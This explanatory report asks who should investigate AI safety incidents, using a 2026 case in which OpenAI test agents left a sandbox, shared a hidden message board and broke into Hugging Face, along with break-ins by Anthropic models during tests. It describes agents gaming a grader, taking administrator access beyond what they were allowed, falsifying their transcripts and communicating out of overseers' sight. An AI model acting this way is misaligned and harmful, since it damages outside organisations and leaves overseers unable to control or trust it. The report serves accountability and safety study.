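# Who Should Investigate AI Safety Incidents: Developers, Hired Firms, Independent Auditors or Public Bodies

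## What happened in 2026, and who can investigate an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of a company's entire code among recent cases. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that the airline did not choose, investigates the cause. AI has no settled equivalent. The developer, the company that builds and trains the system, usually holds the evidence, picks any outside investigators and decides what they may publish.

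American federal law leaves most decisions about disclosing AI incidents to the companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal duty on developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. The matter had become pressing in July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

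### Incidents, near misses and the words around them

Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, which end without harm, in line with usage in safety science. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly do so an "AI hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also uses "incident" only for events that cause harm. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim could find no consensus on the definition.

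The gap matters for cases such as one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model being tested was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the live State Department website and used the real form. It filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. This counts as a near miss for Wei and Heim but probably only as a hazard for the OECD, so a reporting law based on the OECD's wording might not cover it.

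People disagree partly because they want incident reports for different purposes. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. A system designed for learning benefits from every near miss that people report voluntarily, but the threat of a fine discourages them from reporting. Reporting thresholds tend to be higher in systems designed for accountability, because these must specify incidents serious enough to punish.

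Legislators have set different thresholds for reporting AI incidents. California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to report certain safety incidents, but state officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation to follow. A proposed US federal law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover more than actual harm. It might include attempts by a model to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Department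 of Commerce.

People also disagree about whether a given event is a safety matter or a security matter. Wei and Heim define safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security work as protecting the AI system from outsiders. For Hugging Face, the July attack was plainly a security breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the event mainly as a security issue. Only later did OpenAI come to see misalignment behind it, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks by means their developer did not intend. The label determines which team is called in. Security staff find and fix the vulnerability, but working out why the models exploited it is a different job that needs different evidence.

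That second job is an investigation, which is done after an incident to establish what happened and why. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers run many before any release. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, and it can take place when nothing has gone wrong. The same people may do all three, but the distinction is still useful because the July incident began during an evaluation.

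### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which means that the model issues commands and software carries them out. For much of this work, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and they found that they could leave notes for one another there. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI dates the first stray file on that server to 20 April and the first message to 12 May, when an agent posted a request for someone to upload a file it was missing. Other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own.

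By 26 May agents had also reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions. Around the same time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden connections, but its warning did not spread widely. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not realize that the message board existed or understand what it meant. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early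 signals.

OpenAI had an incident by late May if the definition includes near misses, but not until July if it requires harm to somebody else.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the full extent of the models' abilities. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

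By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems by combining login credentials that people had left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

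The agent counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

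Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not tell which model was behind them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that same day. Nobody at OpenAI connected this with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' part on 21 July.

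OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face did not hold up well. That statement (OpenAI, 2026) described models so fixed on the test that they tried to get its solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, METR reported that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes agents that set out to cheat by finding solutions online. The damage to Hugging Face is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because a model that looks up answers is a more familiar problem than hundreds of agents working together to deceive a grader.

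Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that soon after the July disclosure, developers identified similar incidents at firms other than OpenAI that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

### What an incident leaves behind

METR could correct the story about motive because OpenAI had handed over transcripts. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Transcripts are the best evidence of why an agent did something, but Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.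 The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Infrastructure logs record who logged in, which computers exchanged data and what changed on a disk, so investigators can check a transcript against them. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for datasets, including a copy of the message board that OpenAI had collected on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board's server. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered or deleted messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

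Training data and records of training runs can help show where a behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed its own and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common over training runs that fed into the main research model. In some cases the model had been rewarded for them. METR's investigation did not check this finding, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside its scope.

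Staff remember things that logs don't record, such as why the on-call responders let the evaluation continue on 27 June. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Those conversations covered the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, but the quality of OpenAI's response was out of scope.

The model itself is also evidence. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators may need to reconstruct an incident with the same version of the model in the same environment to find its cause. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model soon after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a system that had just broken into another company, but it prevented METR from running any experiments on the model most responsible. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either.

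The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. Users, outside testers and companies that build products on a model may witness an incident, but they often lack the chains of thought and system documentation that would explain it. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which seldom include sensitive records. The developer may also delete evidence before an investigator arrives, and a contractual right of access is then of little use. In 2025, when Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time.

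The victim of an attack also holds evidence. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intruders' movements from it within hours. It could see from the log what they had done on its servers, but not whose model they ran on. Settling that took evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry.

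Incidents involving models that anyone can download and run are harder to investigate. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the company that trained the model would have no transcripts to give investigators, and the person running the model would be unlikely to volunteer them.

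### Four kinds of investigator, and three levers

Where the developer does hold the evidence, four kinds of investigator might examine it. The first is the developer itself, using its own staff and firms it hires, as OpenAI did with the security company CrowdStrike. The second is invited investigators, outsiders who work with the developer's consent and take no fee from it, as METR and Redwood did. The third is standing auditors, who would have rights of access that the developer had agreed to before anything went wrong. Some of them might be embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. The fourth is a public investigating body, which would be a government agency with legal power to obtain evidence and publish its findings.

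The first steps in Washington have dealt more with reporting incidents than with investigating them. According to Hoefer, a White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. A day later, federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them.

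An investigator without legal powers depends on the developer in three ways. One is that the developer decides who investigates, and whether any outsider does. As Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out, no rule required OpenAI to publish as much as it did, and letting in outside researchers was a further voluntary step. Even an unpaid outsider has a conflict of interest if they hope to be invited again, because that hope gives them a reason to favour one finding.

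The developer also has control over the scope of an investigation, meaning the questions, dates and systems it may cover. OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with METR and Redwood, including one that OpenAI requested. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. It also left out the May messages and the agents' advance through OpenAI's own network after 13 July, and the public has little beyond OpenAI's word on those two matters. A developer can also relax these limits. METR's team had planned to spend two days on the premises, and OpenAI invited it back twice to look at fuller data.

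The last way a developer can control an investigation is by restricting what is published. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal specified information. A prior-approval term bars publication until the developer consents. Redaction removes passages from a report before publication, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in broad outline. METR also printed a redaction statement on the report's first page, which is an investigator's note on whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text marks. A developer's report on itself comes with no such note. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging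 Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about it.

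## The case for investigation by the developer and firms it hires

The developer is the obvious candidate to investigate an AI incident. Its engineers know how the system fits together, can start within hours, and can read every record without any of it leaving the company. The developer also usually has its own reasons to find the true cause. In July, agents took over part of OpenAI's research network, and a company that misdiagnoses that sort of failure is likely to suffer it again. If its staff lack the skills, it can hire specialists, who can also check its conclusions.

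### Speed and access

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing but moved quickly once it did. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main research model. An outside team would probably still have been waiting for access to the systems. Few people want to take emergency response away from developers, but it is hard to separate from investigation. OpenAI's responders, for example, found the link to Hugging Face while they were cleaning up.

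Anthropic's search of its own records is better evidence for self-investigation, because no victim had complained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and went through 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, so an outside investigator would have had no reason to start looking.

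Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search that large. An outside investigator would struggle even more. The same article notes that Anthropic still took until August to find a break-in from January.

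The records of an AI incident also often contain passwords and working attacks, which is a reason to limit who sees them. Hugging Face analysed its intruders' log on its own machines partly so that no credentials would leave the company. It had first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A developer can presumably lift such restrictions on its own models. OpenAI had even more to protect, since on 19 July agents read 956 entries in the store where it keeps passwords and keys. Giving outsiders the full logs before the company had replaced those credentials would have created a new risk.

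### What OpenAI told about itself

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows how much a developer can investigate when it decides to. Its account begins well before the period that METR and Redwood examined. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to trick the internal package server into fetching the files, but failed and left a stray file behind. On 26 May, other agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online to build a small relay on Hugging Face's platform, and reached the internet through it. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, though OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two events.

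The report also covers the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was outside METR and Redwood's scope. From 9 July, an agent planted its own software on the package server under the name of a trusted test program. Any test machine that requested the trusted program could have run the agent's code instead, although OpenAI found no sign that one did. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of the package server. Agents also read passwords and keys that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, which a company that cared only about its reputation could have used as an excuse to leave it out.

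OpenAI was also fairly frank about training. It searched the written reasoning in millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour, which nobody without its training records could have done. In one exercise, an agent that had been asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future. In another, an agent gave itself full control of its machine so that it could change the time on a social media post. These damaging admissions are the best evidence that a developer can investigate itself honestly.

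But the report's claims about repairs are harder to rely on. OpenAI now uses software to read its agents' chains of thought and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also claims that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims may be right, but OpenAI tested its own repairs, described some of the experiments as preliminary, and kept its planned repairs outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work.

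OpenAI's report gives the least detail about people's decisions. In June, on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation after responders had found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and as a way into the network. The report does not explain why continuing seemed acceptable. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also attributes the incident to a rare confluence of events, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that cheating and probing had been growing during training. An independent author would probably have examined that inconsistency.

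### What CrowdStrike added

OpenAI could answer that it did not work alone. In July it promised that outside advisers would take part in its review and that a safety committee of its board would oversee the work. The best known of those advisers was CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says it engaged "to validate key findings" and to help identify improvements. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says CrowdStrike was one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers.

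The report does not identify the findings that CrowdStrike checked, the evidence it saw or any point on which it disagreed. American companies often hire forensic firms through their lawyers, partly because legal privilege may then keep the firm's work out of court. That is reasonable for a company that might face lawsuits, but it discourages publication. CrowdStrike's involvement suggests that competent people looked at the facts, but readers can't conclude much more without seeing what the firm checked and found.

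### The victim's account, and a missing wiki

Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack in late July, by which time OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to the summary quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face sorted the attackers' actions into some 6,280 clusters. It had retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, deciphered most of the material they had encrypted, and matched the results against its own records.

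When OpenAI's longer report came out in August, Forlini still found it less technical than Hugging Face's, which had included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is nearly all text. Forlini noticed that, besides the prompt, it leaves out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. It quotes the short request for a file that an agent posted on 12 May, but its example of agents trading test answers is hypothetical. Other researchers need evidence such as code or logs to test a report's claims.

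The victim's account also had limits. Hugging Face did not name the product through which the agents had escaped, and OpenAI disclosed that it was Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR later found that this was not the main motive. Even a detailed record of what an intruder did on a server does not show why the intruder did it. Hugging Face was also reporting on its own security, although it had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

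A more troubling gap in OpenAI's account emerged in September. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found AI agents using a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

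OpenAI's technical report, published less than two weeks before, does not mention the wiki. The episode may have been unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers were relying on visits to a website to infer what OpenAI knew. But Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had warned of this kind of omission about a month earlier, in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They credited the companies for coming forward, but argued that the public has no way to know what it isn't being told. A long and candid report doesn't solve that problem, because readers can judge only the incidents the developer chose to include.

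### Anthropic, Irregular and the faulty test

Anthropic's three break-ins began in tests supplied by Irregular, a security company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

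In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model Opus 4.7 attacked that website in four runs. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then stole. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

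In July, Anthropic first diagnosed its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' reasoning had included statements that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took those statements at face value. In its post, Anthropic also listed several ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what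 Claude believed based on what Claude said, and explained that it had been trying to disclose quickly. Speed is the best argument for letting the developer investigate, but here it contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

The reported facts changed as well as the interpretation. The July account of the Opus 4.7 attack mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. There was also a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while assembling material for METR to examine. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the internal one before the outside investigators had written anything.

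Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, along with the Mythos 5 transcript, so that other researchers could check its interpretation. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, had asked the company for a detailed transcript of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report does not contain one.

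Anthropic also acted on what it found. At the end of August, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to cutting off internet access by default, verifying this before each evaluation, and confirming that every exercise has a solution. It also asked them to state what is off limits as an instruction, because "you should not access the internet" still applies if a model discovers that it can. A developer can make such changes in weeks because it controls the contracts.

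Irregular investigated itself. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it accepts that it chose a fictional name that matched a real domain and that its checks failed to catch the match. It says it disabled the evaluation, reviewed the logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions. It also reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed them.

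Irregular's post is much vaguer about the most important fault, which was that the machines had internet access at all. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described three. Irregular may mean only the scenario that affected several of its customers, but it gives no specifics about the PyPI attack, the case that worried Anthropic most. It says that the website its customers' models attacked lacked several common security practices. It also plays down the models' part, saying that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September findings.

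Irregular's customers had some reason to accept its version, because a misconfigured test is a less alarming explanation than a reckless model and puts much of the fault on a supplier. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed that company's breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI (2026) gave a fuller account of its own case, but relied on Irregular's investigation for what its model had done with the victim's credentials and for the assurance that the problem was over. OpenAI's public statement therefore included a contractor's findings about the contractor's own mistake. Irregular also waited to publish its post until its customers had commented, out of respect for what it called their respective processes.

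A contractor in this position has to protect both its own reputation and its clients'. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected any other clients. A supplier that keeps client information confidential might well decline even if it had nothing to hide. But the public then depends on each client to come forward, and a client that hasn't searched its transcripts may not know it has anything to report.

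The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a comparable failure at about the same time and handled it more directly. It had deliberately given agents internet access during a hacking exercise, and some of them went beyond the exercise and acted against real services. According to OpenAI's account, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute then identified 19 events and named its own instructions as a possible cause, since it had not told the agents how they could use the internet. An organisation can evidently investigate its own mistakes and report them plainly. This may be easier for the institute because it doesn't sell tests to the companies whose models it examines.

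### When a client pays for bad news

The record of investigations by hired law firms is longer than the record of AI incidents, and two investigations from the same period had very different results. The first concerned Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators but did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month.

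Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the technical causes. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise paid for and published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It said that managers had relied on the video instead of explaining what happened, even though bad internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.

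On the most serious question, however, the lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The second investigation followed OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. A committee of the new board oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety and stated that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.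 The summary did not describe the actions that had caused the breakdown.

Each company paid the firm that investigated it, and both firms saw a large amount of internal evidence, so payment alone can't explain the difference (the wider evidence on paid auditors comes later). Regulators probably explain much of it, because Cruise had permits to recover and OpenAI did not. Cruise could not run driverless cars in California until the state restored its permits, and federal agencies were already asking questions, so a page of reassurance would have been useless to it.

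The two clients also needed different things from their investigators. Cruise's chief executive had resigned in November 2023 and the company had dismissed nine other executives in December, so a harsh report mainly criticised people who had left and helped the remaining managers show that they had broken with the past. OpenAI had just reinstated the man at the centre of its review, and a harsh report would have reopened the crisis. Two cases can't show which of these pressures mattered more. But publishing the full Cruise report had a separate benefit, because it let outsiders compare the lawyers' reasoning with what prosecutors later established, which nobody could do with WilmerHale's reasoning.

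OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident falls somewhere between the two. Researchers and executives publicly called for details within days, and the company responded by releasing far more than it had in 2024. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, and CrowdStrike's findings, like WilmerHale's, remain private.

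## The case for invited investigators who take no fee

One outside team published its own account of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. They took no fee, and they learned facts about the agents that are not in OpenAI's report.

METR had been asking developers for this kind of access. About a week after OpenAI's admission, the technology news site The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Investigators would mainly try to establish what "motives" had driven the agents and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

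The argument for working by invitation starts from the developer's control of the evidence. No outside researcher had a legal right to read OpenAI's transcripts, so the realistic alternative in August was OpenAI's report alone. Even a narrow outside investigation was better than that. Arriving early also helped, because OpenAI was still investigating and its researchers were already working on the data and could collect more on request. Someone who arrives a year later has to rely on what the company kept and what its staff remember.

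How an investigation goes can also affect whether developers allow the next one. A developer takes a risk when it lets outsiders in, and if the experience goes badly, it and every other developer that was watching can refuse next time. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and said it wants to give companies fewer reasons to keep incidents private. An investigator with that aim has an obvious motive to be gentle, and METR acknowledges that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

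Refusing a fee removes one reason for leniency, but the team still depended on OpenAI. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work, and raised the limit twice, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The two sides settled the terms on 29 July, and the team started that evening. It could investigate which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These questions closely resembled ones METR had already published as a template for such investigations. OpenAI asked the team to also investigate whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour.

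The team could have used OpenAI's question as an excuse to blame the test, but the answer was still useful. METR estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into by the prescribed method. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks.

Under the agreement, the team also could not examine three questions included in METR's published model: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. This was a substantial concession, because METR had publicly called for research into the origins of such behaviour only days earlier.

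Everything else was out of scope too, including the extent of the security breach, whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and repairs. The team did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. All seven agreed questions concerned the agents and their test, not what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

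The agreed period under investigation was 26 June to 13 July, though press accounts sometimes give it as one week. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so one week is still a fair description of the period the evidence covers.

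The team saw one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, which OpenAI supplied at the team's request. It came from the agent that OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator access. That agent had found other agents' notes and remarked that they were trying to help one another, but the team had almost no other evidence of how this cooperation had developed. OpenAI attested that the gap left out no critical steps, and the team had to accept this.

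### Three visits, three sets of evidence

On its first visit, which ended on 31 July, the team began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board containing about 150,000 entries. It asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the full set arrived late on the final day. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to send them. The team eventually pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

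On 1 August the team sent OpenAI a first draft, in which it said it could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later it sent an optional proposal for broader data collection, which would show whether the team had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI decided against this, saying it would take substantial additional time, but invited the team back to ask questions and spend longer with the existing data.

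On its second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team searched its transcripts for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find who had written only three of those. In its next draft, the team warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts captured roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

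OpenAI had chosen those 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That was a sensible way to find the intruders quickly, but it left out most of what the agents had done. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest, but it measured how much it had left out only after outsiders pointed out the omission.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the combined total was about 1,300. When the team repeated its test on 100 messages, it could identify the likely author of 99. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for that week.

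The additional evidence changed the report a good deal. After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the larger set of evidence, it could follow projects from one agent to the next and put them in order. It also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. One label that appeared throughout the messages turned out to be the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work, though it had looked like the name of a phase in a larger project.

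If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have included none of these findings. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it. The team also had some influence, because it was free to describe the gaps in its evidence, and OpenAI would presumably rather supply more transcripts than have the team report that most were missing. But an invited investigator can only ask for evidence, and if OpenAI had declined to collect the third set, the team would have had to publish a much weaker report or none.

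### What the team found

The finding that attracted the most attention corrected the motive for the attack. The agents had targeted Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the automated grader. They had worked out the answers within hours and could have had perfect scores at once, but they expected the grader to check for cheating because they had read the research paper describing the test. They attacked partly to learn about this check, which METR reports was not in OpenAI's version of the test.

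The evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests. The team used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the grader worked, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts at the tasks. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's original explanation was therefore incomplete, but it was probably right about a minority of the agents.

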